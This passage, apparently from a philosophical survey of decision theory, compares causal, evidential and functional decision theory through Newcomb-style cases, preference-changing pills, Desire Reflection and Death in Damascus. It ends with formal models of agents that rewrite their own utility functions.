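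A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and reply that nobody can affect a copy that somebody else already has. How much this weakness harms an agent depends on who holds old copies of it and how well they can use them to predict it. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent's own programmers might be able to predict it with 90% accuracy, so it could face this kind of problem even without a blackmailer.

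### Changing preferences and changing the rule

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a rule for a causal agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem. An agent following the rule takes one box in that problem and maximises causal expected utility in every other situation. If Petra adopted this rule before the prediction, she would gain as much as she would from the pill and would still want only money.

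The pill has side effects that the patched rule doesn't. Suppose Petra later comes across two boxes that no predictor has touched, with $1,000 in one and an unknown amount in the other. With the patched rule she takes both, but if she has taken the pill she leaves the $1,000, because she wants to take only one box wherever she finds two. The pill gains her $979,000 in a Newcomb problem with a later prediction, so losing $1,000 on each of 979 ordinary pairs of boxes would cancel that gain.

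The pill also has to be the right strength. If the smaller prize were $3,000, an urge worth $2,000 would no longer stop her from taking it. The predictor would foresee that and leave the other box empty. A pill that created an urge worth $1,000,000 would solve this problem, but she would then turn down almost a million dollars when nobody was predicting her.

She might also find it hard to change back. After the game, her original preferences would favour taking an antidote, but she would no longer have them. The antidote would stop her from doing something she now values, so she would have the same reason to refuse it that Nadia had to refuse the job at the opera house.

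The pill's one theoretical advantage is that Petra can keep following CDT. After taking it, she values one box at p × $1,000,000 + $2,000 and both boxes at p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes one box to maximise her causal expected utility. If she rewrites her decision rule instead, she will want only money when she reaches the boxes, and she will take one box even though CDT tells her to take both. CDT can therefore recommend that an agent change her preferences without recommending that she abandon CDT. It recommends abandoning CDT only if she can also change her decision rule, and then it often does, because changing the rule does less damage to what she now wants.

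### Whether a theory should recommend itself

A decision rule is self-recommending if someone who followed it would act in a way that the rule ranks as best. The idea comes from Brian Skyrms, who pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) gives a precise version that compares complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could face.

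Meacham excludes cases where the agent expects its preferences to change. Suppose someone who values the happiness of others knows that she will come to value only money. Any sensible rule will rank spending her life promoting happiness above what she will actually do. This isn't a fault in the rule, because her later decisions will serve different ends. Nadia's preference for a future in which she doesn't love opera is therefore not an objection to CDT or EDT. Petra's case is an objection to CDT, because if she refuses the pill, she will have the same preferences at the boxes as she has now, and CDT still ranks the choice it would recommend there below the one she would make if she took the pill.

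EDT also fails the test, since it recommends taking the pill in the transparent cases. In another example, from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million. He sends it only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent knows this. Once it has the message, EDT recommends paying, because paying would mean there was no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

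Before any message arrives, EDT would recommend a pill that made the agent hate paying. An agent disposed to pay can expect to lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. One disposed to refuse can expect to lose only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. The pill is therefore worth $99.6 million, even if the researcher has already made his prediction, because whether there is a scandal doesn't depend on the agent's disposition. A causal agent has no use for the pill here because it will refuse anyway.

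Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct decision theory should recommend its own use. They allow that a theory that advises people to abandon it as soon as they can may deserve credit for revealing its own flaws, but they consider it a poor account of rational choice. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would replace CDT with something better, but would stop at a successor that still gives in to Retro Blackmail. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that CDT's advice changes over time and don't think this makes it irrational.

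Derek Parfit gives a more general reason to reject the self-recommendation test. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but while it is working, the man does things that really are irrational, such as telling the robber to go ahead.

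David Gauthier argued that if it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is rational to act on that disposition even when keeping a promise will be worse for us. In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replies that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. He points out that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. A disposition to ignore threats might protect someone for years and then get him killed when he meets a person who carries out threats regardless.

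Applied to Petra, Parfit's reply is that CDT can be right about both the pill and the boxes. Under CDT, she should become someone who takes one box, but if she doesn't, she should take both. These recommendations are consistent because they concern different choices with different effects. The reply shows that advising people to follow another rule isn't self-contradictory, though it doesn't show that CDT is correct.

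Yudkowsky agrees that a good theory can recommend its own replacement. In his Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by taking whichever comes first alphabetically. The agent can't take that box because she has calculated that it is the best choice, since the superintelligence can see how she decides. Any parent who maximised expected utility and could rewrite herself to choose alphabetically would do so, and this is no objection to maximising expected utility.

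So Yudkowsky applies the test only to problems he considers fair. In a fair problem, what the agent gets may depend on what it does or would do, but not on how it reaches its decision. By this standard, Petra's problem is fair. The predictor gives the same treatment to everyone it expects to take one box, whether they took a pill or were persuaded by an argument. It would be unfair if the predictor left the box empty for anyone who had taken a pill. (Nozick's original problem isn't quite fair in this sense, because his predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin.)

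A causal decision theorist can adopt a narrower standard, on which a problem is fair only if the outcome depends solely on what the agent has done, not on what somebody expects it to do. Yudkowsky grants that no rule does better than CDT on such problems. Each side can then say that its theory does best on every problem it considers fair. Choosing between the two standards requires deciding whether an agent is responsible for a correct forecast of its choice, which is close to the original dispute over Newcomb's problem.

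### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers reliably end up richer. This is also an objection to CDT, and it applies even if agents can't change their preferences.

David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had the chance to get the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. They were poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Joyce later argued, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that a two-boxer can wish she were the sort of person who takes one box, because she is wishing for that person's options without approving of that person's choice.

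This reply explains why Petra can want the pill before the prediction and see no reason to take one box afterwards. But Meacham finds it an unsatisfying answer to EDT because it shows only that CDT is consistent. An evidentialist doesn't accept that taking one box is irrational, so she won't accept that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Causal decision theorists have also looked for cases in which evidential agents end up poorer. Gibbard and Harper's example was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where followers of both theories take both boxes and usually get $1,000. Someone who would take only one box whatever she saw would usually get $1 million. If wealth is a sign of rationality, both theories fail in this case.

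Frank Arntzenius found a case in which causal agents do better than evidential ones. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet it is about to make. A causal agent ignores the prediction and always bets on the Yankees, for an expected profit of 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if told it will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told it will lose. It can expect to lose $7 over the series.

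Meacham's paper is about whether it matters that an agent could avoid such losses by binding itself. In 2004, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended the principle that if a theory leads to bad results only for agents that can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. In one of their examples, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the one before. Each slice is worth taking, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10, while the whole apple is worth only 1. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred slices, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

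Meacham shows that the principle would help EDT more than CDT in the argument about riches. Before looking into the transparent boxes, an evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to taking one box, and before hearing from the predictor, it would commit to betting on the Yankees. A causal agent with the same ability would still be poor if the prediction came before it was born, since no commitment could then affect the prediction. Petra's pill works like a binding commitment, and the table shows the same pattern. With the pill available, she can expect $990,000 in all four cases under EDT, but in only two under CDT.

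Meacham rejects the principle anyway. Giving an agent the option to bind itself creates a new decision problem, and a theory that gives bad advice in the original problem can't be defended by the good advice it would give in the new one. That defence would work if no rule could do better without binding, but some rules can.

He constructs one such rule, cohesive decision theory. An agent that follows it does what it would have bound itself to do at the start. It ranks whole strategies by the beliefs and utilities it began with, then carries out the best one. Write P_0,S(w) for its initial probability of world w on the supposition that it follows strategy S, and u_0 for its initial utility function. The value of S is

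Σ_w P_0,S(w) · u_0(w)

The supposition can be causal or evidential. The agent still responds to what it learns, because a strategy can specify different acts for different evidence.

The formula's use of u_0 matters a great deal for an agent whose preferences change. After a year at the opera house, Nadia would still have to give her money to the clinic. Meacham also offers a version that uses the agent's current utilities instead of its initial ones, and under it she would fund the opera. Both versions coordinate an agent's choices over time, but only the first always judges those choices by the agent's original preferences.

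Meacham concedes that rules of this kind have odd results too. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at a bar would do best to go there and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even if she thinks she will probably start drinking. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Meacham concludes only that these cases count against both CDT and EDT, and he allows that one of them may still be the best theory overall.

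In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) connects rationality with riches in another way, through a debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer, Chloe, comes to endorse a new causal theory on which the long-run sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates, not how much it has. In Newcomb's problem, taking the second box adds $1,000 to whatever the agent would otherwise have had. By the same measure, Petra creates wealth if she takes the pill before the prediction but destroys $1,000 if she takes it afterwards. An evidentialist can object that counting only the wealth a choice causes assumes that CDT is right, just as Lewis thought that counting all the wealth correlated with it assumes that EDT is right.

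### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which Petra would never need the pill. FDT treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function of the agent's beliefs and goals. The agent asks which output would have the best results. In the formula that CDT and EDT share, P_A(w) becomes the probability of w supposing that the function outputs A.

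The difference matters when something else computes the same function. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If the sum had a different answer, both would display it. Likewise, if Petra's decision function told her to take one box, an accurate predictor's model of that function would have given the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case of it, but correlation alone isn't enough.

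FDT therefore recommends taking one box in all four versions of Petra's problem, even when she can see that the box is full. She can expect $990,000 without the pill, so she should pay nothing for it. Each of the ten copies should decline the engineers' offer, because they all compute the same function. Owen should accept his treatment, because his hidden trait isn't a model of how he decides and would have been the same if his function had given a different output.

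Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to support this distinction between predictors and hidden traits. Before the predictor made its forecast, a causal agent would bind itself to take one box. But it would never bind itself to decline a treatment like Owen's, however early it could, because doing so couldn't change whether it had the trait. So the two cases differ even by the standards of CDT, although they look alike once the prediction has been made.

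An agent that takes only the full, transparent box leaves behind $1,000 that it can see and could take. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem from Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend not paying, so an agent that follows either theory can't honestly promise to pay and will probably be left behind. Many people think it is rational to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem has the same structure as the transparent-box problem, so it is hard to justify paying the driver but taking both boxes.

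The main objection to FDT is that it can require an agent to knowingly choose a worse option. The philosopher William MacAskill gave an extreme example in 2019. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill anyone who takes that box, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box only because it expected the agent to take the right one. FDT recommends taking the left box, because an agent disposed to do so will almost never find a bomb there and will save $100.

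A defender of FDT can say that such an agent will practically never face the situation in the example, and that it makes no sense to judge a gamble with those odds by the one case in which it fails. This is a good argument for wanting to be an agent that would go left, but it doesn't obviously show that an agent who sees the bomb should go left. Parfit drew this distinction against Gauthier, and FDT's defenders have to reject it, at least for problems they consider fair.

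FDT also requires an agent to consider what would happen if its decision function gave a different output, which is logically impossible because a mathematical function always gives the same output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They expect the difficulty to be technical, because mathematicians already reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

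The gap matters more for agents that change their preferences. Petra's function takes her goals as an input, so she would be running the same function on different inputs before and after the pill. If a predictor modelled her only as she was before the pill, it isn't clear what she should suppose about that model when she considers how to choose afterwards. She would need to know how far the function's output for one set of goals depends on its output for another, and she can't learn this from the comparison with two calculators working on the same sum.

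## Changes and choices the agent can foresee regretting

The pill would have changed Petra's utility function. An agent can also come to want a different option by learning something, while its utility function stays fixed, as the diner did when she heard how old the oysters were. The diner couldn't have foreseen her change of mind, but some agents know in advance which option they will wish they had taken, even though they don't yet know what they will learn.

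### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He states the idea as a principle called Desire Reflection:

Des_1(X) = E_1(Des_2(X))

Des_1(X) is how desirable a person now finds X, all things considered. E_1(Des_2(X)) is the average of the values she might give X later, weighted by how likely she now thinks each is. The principle is modeled on the Reflection Principle for probabilities, which Pettigrew needed for his result about Effie.

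The principle still allows people to change their tastes. In a note to the published version, *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008), Arntzenius explains that someone can prefer the taste of bananas today and know that she will prefer the taste of oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch and knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch. A merchant could exploit this reversal by charging her a few cents to change her order today and a few more to change it back tomorrow. She might foresee this and refuse the first offer, but Arntzenius still finds the reversal deeply worrying.

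Under the full principle, Nadia would be wrong to take the job at the opera house, however large the donation to the clinic, because she would know that her ranking of the two gifts was going to reverse. Arntzenius's case against EDT needs only the weaker claim that learning something should not by itself lead an agent to violate the principle, which applies when the utility function stays fixed. He defends this claim by imagining a friend who starts with your beliefs and utilities and then learns something she isn't allowed to tell you. If she advises you what to do, you should take her advice. Your later self is in the same position once she knows more than you do.

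### Mary's two boxes

Arntzenius argues that EDT violates even the weaker principle. Mary, who values only money, faces Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes, $1 in box B and either $10 or nothing in box A, and a predictor that is 90% accurate. The news values are

V(A only) = 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0 = $9

V(both) = 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2

Under EDT, she types "A only" into a computer. An hour later, somebody will read her instruction and pay her. In the meantime, she will see what is in the boxes. By then she won't be completely sure what she typed, so she can still compute a news value for each choice. If she sees that box A is empty, taking only A is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1. If she sees $10 in it, the values are $10 and $11. Whatever she sees, she will hope she typed "both", and she knows this before she types anything.

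We can see why this happens by working out the average that Desire Reflection asks for. Let p be Mary's present probability that box A is full. The average later value of taking only A is 10p dollars, and the average later value of taking both is 10p + 1. These are the values CDT gives the two options now. The same is true in general. If the agent is going to learn which dependency hypothesis K is true, it will later value an act A at V(A and K), and the average of these values is

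Σ_K P(K) · V(A and K) = U(A)

When the news settles K, then, Desire Reflection requires V(A) to equal U(A), so an evidential agent violates it whenever the two theories disagree about an act's value. Arntzenius counts this against EDT. An evidentialist can answer that the principle assumes what Arntzenius wants to prove, because it averages over the news using P(K) even though the agent's choice is evidence about K.

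Arntzenius's proof that CDT satisfies the principle uses the same sum. If an act and a dependency hypothesis together fix the outcome, news can change only the agent's confidence in the hypotheses. By the Reflection Principle, the agent's expected later confidence in each hypothesis equals its present confidence, so the expected later value of each act equals its present value. When acts have chancy results, the proof covers only news about the world before the act, and each hypothesis must specify the chances of those results.

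### Schwarz's lottery

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied in a blog post, *Desire Reflection*, that the argument doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. In his version, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, she still has a 0.01% chance of winning through an administrative error. Buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she buys.

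Later she forgets whether she bought the ticket, and then learns whether she won. If she won, having bought a ticket is worth $999 to her and not having bought one is worth $1,000. If she lost, the values are −$1 and $0. Either way, she will hope she didn't buy a ticket, and she could have predicted this. But she was obviously right to buy it. Schwarz concludes that it can be rational to do something you are certain you will later hope you didn't do.

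He keeps a different principle that is easy to confuse with Arntzenius's:

Des_1(X | Des_2(X) = x) = x

On this principle, X should be worth x to a person now, on the assumption that they will later value it at x. Mary satisfies it because, if she will later value not buying at $1,000, she must have won, and winning without having bought a ticket is worth $1,000 to her now. She also satisfies it in the two-box case, so it gives no reason to reject EDT.

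The lottery is a weaker objection to CDT than to Arntzenius's use of the principle against EDT. Suppose that Mary follows CDT and is fairly sure she bought a ticket, and that there is a fact about whether she would have won with one. If she learns that she won, she is glad she bought the ticket, because she can infer that she would almost certainly have won nothing without it. If she learns that she lost, she wishes she hadn't bought it. The expected later value of buying is 0.5 × $999 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $499, the same as its value to her now. Her certain regret in Schwarz's example comes from measuring both options by news value. If there is no fact about what would have happened, Arntzenius's proof doesn't apply, because a lottery result isn't news about the world before she decided.

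Schwarz later defended a related principle about which option is more worth choosing in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it without knowing the answer. This supports taking both boxes, and he thinks evidentialists need to explain what is wrong with it. He also gives a practical argument, in which Mary registers her choice, sees the boxes, and can then switch for a small fee. Under EDT, her favourite plan is to take only box A and not switch, but she can't carry it out, because she will want to switch whatever she sees.

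Arif Ahmed tried to give a counterexample that would persuade people on both sides. Before a battle, you can spend your money on armour or on drink, and you should buy the armour. But suppose that before you buy anything, a time-traveller tells you whether you will survive. If you are going to die, the armour is a waste of money, and if you are going to live, you don't need it. So you would prefer the drink after either message, but you should still buy the armour if you hear neither.

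Schwarz doesn't share the intuition about the messages. If you hear that you will die and decide against the armour, you should expect to die from a blow that the armour might have stopped, which is a reason to buy it after all. He suspects that people will disagree about the armour as they do about Newcomb's problem. If he is right, neither example can settle the dispute, but the two sides still differ in how they should treat information before they get it.

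### Paying not to know

In Gallow's Pay for Ignorance case, Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, a predictor that is never wrong studied Sia's program and forecast whether Sia would hand over one paperclip today. If the predictor forecast that Sia would, it awarded Sia 100 paperclips in advance. Before deciding whether to hand over the paperclip, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the forecast.

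| Before hearing the forecast | Afterwards | Paperclips Sia should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 90 to stay ignorant | Hand over 1 | 9 |
| Pay 90 to stay ignorant | Hand over nothing | −90 |
| Pay nothing and hear the forecast | Hand over 1 | 99 |
| Pay nothing and hear the forecast | Hand over nothing | 0 |

The best plan is to listen to the forecast and hand over the single paperclip anyway, but a sophisticated evidential Sia can't rely on itself to do that. Once it has heard the forecast, its choice is no longer evidence about the award, and handing over a paperclip only leaves it with one fewer. So it expects to get nothing if it listens. If it stays ignorant, handing over the paperclip will still be good evidence of the award, so it will do so and end up with 100 − 1 − 90 = 9 paperclips. It therefore gives up the 90 to avoid hearing the forecast, and it would give up any number below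 99.

Sia would do better by binding its later self to hand over the paperclip. Sia would then not need to spend 90 on ignorance, so it should pay up to 90 to be bound. If it couldn't buy ignorance, it should pay up to 99.

Sia could also change what its later self wants. Suppose it could make itself value handing over one paperclip as much as keeping two. Its later self would then hand one over even after hearing the forecast, and by Sia's present preferences this future is worth 99. Under EDT, it doesn't matter that the forecast has already been made, just as this didn't matter when Petra considered the pill before seeing into the transparent boxes. Sia has this reason to change its preferences because it expects to respond to the forecast in a way it now wants to prevent, whereas a resolute Sia would keep to the plan without the change.

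Gallow remarks that he could have made the same points with a causal agent instead of an evidential one. This is true of the contrast between sophisticated and resolute choice, but the case would have to change slightly. As it stands, a causal Sia would keep the single paperclip whether or not it knew the forecast, so it would never give up 90 to avoid learning it. Suppose instead that the predictor makes its forecast after Sia's first decision. A plan to hand over the paperclip would then cause the award if Sia kept to it, and the plan would be worth 99. A sophisticated causal Sia knows that it won't keep to the plan, so it expects no award and has the same reason as the evidential Sia to bind or alter its later self.

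Desire Reflection implies that free information can't make a causal agent worse off in expectation, as long as learning it affects nothing else the agent cares about and the agent will go on choosing by the same theory and the same utility function. Suppose the agent would choose some act A without any news. On average, it expects to value A as much after the news as it does now, and if the news makes another act look better, it can switch.

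CDT and EDT can both favour keeping an agent ignorant if its preferences are going to change. Suppose Nadia has taken the job at the opera house. Next year she must post one of two sealed envelopes and destroy the other. One will contain a £10,000 cheque for the clinic, and the other a £10,000 cheque for the opera house. If she doesn't know which is which, posting one at random is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 by her present preferences. If somebody tells her, she will post the opera house's cheque, which is worth 2. She should be willing to give up as much as 4 now to stop her later self from finding out. The two theories agree because telling her would cause the opera house to get the money.

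### Death in Damascus

Causal agents can also foresee regret, and for them it comes from learning about their own choice. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, describe a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, whose predictions are very reliable, has already predicted where the man will be and will go there.

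Under EDT, the two cities are equally bad, because he should expect to find Death in whichever one he chooses. Under CDT, he should go wherever Death is less likely to be. But as an online article also called *Death in Damascus* explains, if he sees himself deciding to stay, he learns that staying will be fatal and that he would be safe in Aleppo, which gives him a reason to flee. If he then sees himself fleeing to Aleppo, he learns the opposite and has a reason to stay.

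In Jeffrey's terms, neither choice is ratifiable. Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, and *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes it as an equilibrium concept. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022), the agent in Newcomb's problem must condition on having decided on an option, then check whether that option is still best by the probabilities it would then have.

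Jeffrey hoped that this would let an evidential agent take both boxes. Suppose Mary has decided to take only box A but hasn't yet acted. She should be 90% confident that it is full, so taking only A is worth $9, but taking both would be worth $10, so her decision isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, box A is probably empty, and taking both is worth $2 against $1 for taking only A, so that decision is ratifiable. This calculation relies on a gap between deciding and acting. It assumes that her decision is the evidence about the box, and that acting against it would add no further evidence.

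### A change that no causal agent can be content with

The same instability can arise when the options are sets of preferences. In this invented case, Hana can adopt preference set X or Y, or keep her present preferences. A predictor has already guessed which new set she would adopt and arranged for her to lose 10 if she adopts it. She loses nothing if she adopts the other new set, and 6 if she keeps her present preferences. Whichever new set people adopt, the predictor has foreseen it 90% of the time. Hana judges everything by her present preferences and cares only about these losses.

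EDT gives

V(X) = V(Y) = −0.9 × 10 = −9

V(keep) = −6

so she should keep her preferences. For CDT, let p be her present probability that the predictor guessed X:

U(X) = −10p

U(Y) = −10(1 − p)

The predictor can't have guessed both changes. If p is 0.5, both are rated at −5, and if p is anything else, one of them is rated higher than −5. So whatever she thinks the predictor did, at least one change has a higher rating under CDT than keeping her preferences, which is rated at −6.

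But her beliefs about the predictor change once she has decided. The table shows CDT's ratings after each decision. The last row assumes that if she decides to keep her preferences, she will think the predictor was equally likely to have guessed X or Y.

| Hana has decided to | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Rating of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt X | −9 | −1 | −6 |
| Adopt Y | −1 | −9 | −6 |
| Keep her preferences | −5 | −5 | −6 |

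The option Hana has decided on doesn't get the highest rating in any row, so she has no ratifiable choice under CDT. If she decides on X, she will wish she had decided on Y, and would even rather have kept her preferences. Unlike Cheragh, who would regret her novel because her standards were going to change, Hana regrets her decision while she still has her old preferences. She may stop minding after the change if her new preferences give no weight to X's downside, but X is still no better by her present preferences.

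CDT still satisfies Desire Reflection here. Before Hana decides, when X and Y seem equally likely, she expects to rate X later at either −9 or −1, which average to her present rating of −5. But she will adopt X only if she decides on it, and she will then rate it at −9. An agent can therefore satisfy Arntzenius's equation and still break the rule against foreseeable regret that he meant the equation to capture.

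Under EDT, keeping her preferences is ratifiable for Hana as long as adopting X or Y remains strong evidence of what the predictor guessed, which it may not. In another note, Arntzenius points out that an evidential agent can also be bound to regret its decision if its conditional probabilities change as it deliberates. For example, if the tickle defence worked for Hana, EDT would rate her options as CDT does and also recommend changing her preferences.

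### Whether regret counts against the choice

Arntzenius thinks decision instability is a more serious objection to CDT than the fact that one-boxers end up richer. In a case he takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that will kill every psychopath, including himself if he is one. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He is 99% confident he isn't one, but he thinks someone who presses has a 90% chance of being one. At first, pressing has an expected value under CDT of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. Once Johnny has decided to press, that falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. If he then decides not to press, he becomes sure he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks better again.

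James Joyce denies that CDT tells Johnny to press just because pressing has an expected utility of 8.9. Joyce argues that a causal agent should use all its evidence about what its acts would cause, including, in Johnny's case, the fact that he is leaning towards pressing. Johnny should therefore keep deliberating until his beliefs and inclinations no longer change each other. This happens when he is about 10% confident that he will press and about 9% confident that he is a psychopath. Both options then have an expected utility of 0, and Joyce thinks that Johnny may choose either.

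Hana's deliberation ends when X and Y seem equally likely and are tied at −5. That is still better than the −6 for not changing, so careful deliberation doesn't stop her from changing. She may pick either set, and she will regret the one she picks.

Joyce accepts the regret but doesn't think it shows a mistake. Hana regrets choosing X because of evidence she gets only by choosing it, and if she switched to Y, she would get equally strong evidence against Y. A rule against every choice she knows she will regret would forbid all three of her options. A milder rule, against such a choice only when there is an alternative she wouldn't regret, would forbid none of them, because under CDT she would regret each one. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, likewise finds instability fascinating but not a difficulty for CDT.

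This is a good defence of the man in Damascus. His two options are alike, and however he chose between them, he would wish he had chosen the other. It is less convincing for Hana, because she loses 6 if she keeps her preferences, whatever the predictor guessed. She would regret keeping them by only 1, compared with 8 for adopting X. An evidentialist can add that people who change lose 9 on average. Hana decides to change because she values changing at −5, but she knows she will abandon that estimate as soon as she decides.

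Joyce can reply that this average confuses what a change causes with what it indicates. He would point out that the predictor's guess is fixed, so at least one of the two changes is sure to be better for Hana than keeping her preferences. That is true, but she can't use it to pick the right change, because picking either one is evidence that it is the wrong one.

Arntzenius responds to instability by changing what a decision is. In his theory, which develops Skyrms's work, a rational person finishes deliberating with stable degrees of confidence that they will perform each act, and decision theory evaluates those degrees of confidence instead of the acts. Johnny's decision is then his 10% confidence that he will press. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, since the theory no longer identifies which act is rational.

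Schwarz doubts that it avoids the problem. In his variant of Death in Damascus, Death is only 60% accurate, but Death's sister will immediately kill anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The man should surely pick a city, although neither is ratifiable. Schwarz thinks that a decision theory must cover cases like this, but he isn't sure how it should.

The online article offers another objection, based on a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the man survives. Suppose he must decide about the ticket at the same time as he chooses a city, and Death is never wrong. If he thinks each city gives him a 50% chance of surviving, the ticket is worth $5.50 under CDT, so he buys it. Once he has chosen a city, he knows the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent. *Death in Damascus* calls this a money pump, and observes that letting him reconsider until his decision is stable doesn't help,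 because no decision is stable. Joyce's kind of deliberation doesn't help either, because it leaves him at 50%, where the ticket still seems worth more than its price.

Ahmed adds a merchant who will sell the man a coin toss that even Death can't predict. The coin would give him an even chance of surviving, while choosing for himself would almost certainly be fatal. But when he is evenly divided between the cities, CDT already gives him an even chance of surviving in each, so under CDT he shouldn't pay even a small fee for the coin. If Hana used such a coin to choose between X and Y, the predictor would be wrong half the time and she would lose 5 on average. Under CDT she should pay nothing for the toss, but under EDT she should pay up to 1, since her alternative is to keep her preferences and lose 6.

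In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue that both CDT and EDT face fatal counterexamples, and they propose functional decision theory (FDT) instead. If Hana's predictor works by modelling her decision function, FDT gives the same figures as EDT, −9 for either change and −6 for keeping her preferences, so under FDT she should keep them.

As with Petra's pill, CDT's advice about binding depends on timing. If Hana follows CDT, then before the guess she would expect to adopt X or Y later and lose 9, so she should pay up to 3 to bind herself to her present preferences. After the guess, she would pay to have the binding removed.

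## Formal models of agents that rewrite their utility function

Hana could change her preferences only once, but a program that can edit its own code might be able to do so at every step, and each edit could affect which edits it wants to make later. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled such a program mathematically to find out when Omohundro's argument for goal preservation holds. They concluded that it holds only for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present utility function.

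### Acting and self-modifying in one step

At each time step t, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes in response. An action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, such as making a chess move, and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can keep its current utility function by choosing it again.

In another version of the model, the agent instead chooses its next policy, a rule that specifies an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. The two versions are nearly equivalent. Changing the utility function changes the policy, because the agent then chooses actions according to the new function. The agent can also make any change of policy by adopting a utility function that rewards only following the new policy.

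Learning doesn't count as self-modification in these models. A chess program may change its openings after losing a hundred games, but if its original policy already specified how to respond to those losses, it has new information but the same policy and aims.

The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each score by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, then adds up the results. The highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

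Everitt and colleagues let the agent change itself in any way at any time. They know that real agents have less power to change themselves, but if an agent with unlimited power won't use it, an agent with less won't either.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic valuation

The model allows three ways to value an action at step t:

| Valuation | Value |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_ig[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k) ] |
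| Ignorant | E_ig[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ] |
| Realistic | E_re[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ] |

Here k runs over the steps from t onwards, and h_k is the history up to and including step k. E_ig and E_re are averages over possible futures. In E_ig, the agent's present policy chooses all its later actions, while in E_re, the policy the agent has at each step chooses the action for that step.

A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just afterwards. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout, but ignores that modifying itself would change its later behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present function, and it predicts its later behaviour correctly.

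The ignorant forecast isn't a mistake for a resolute agent. Such an agent would keep to its original plan whatever it came to want, so E_ig would be the right average to use.

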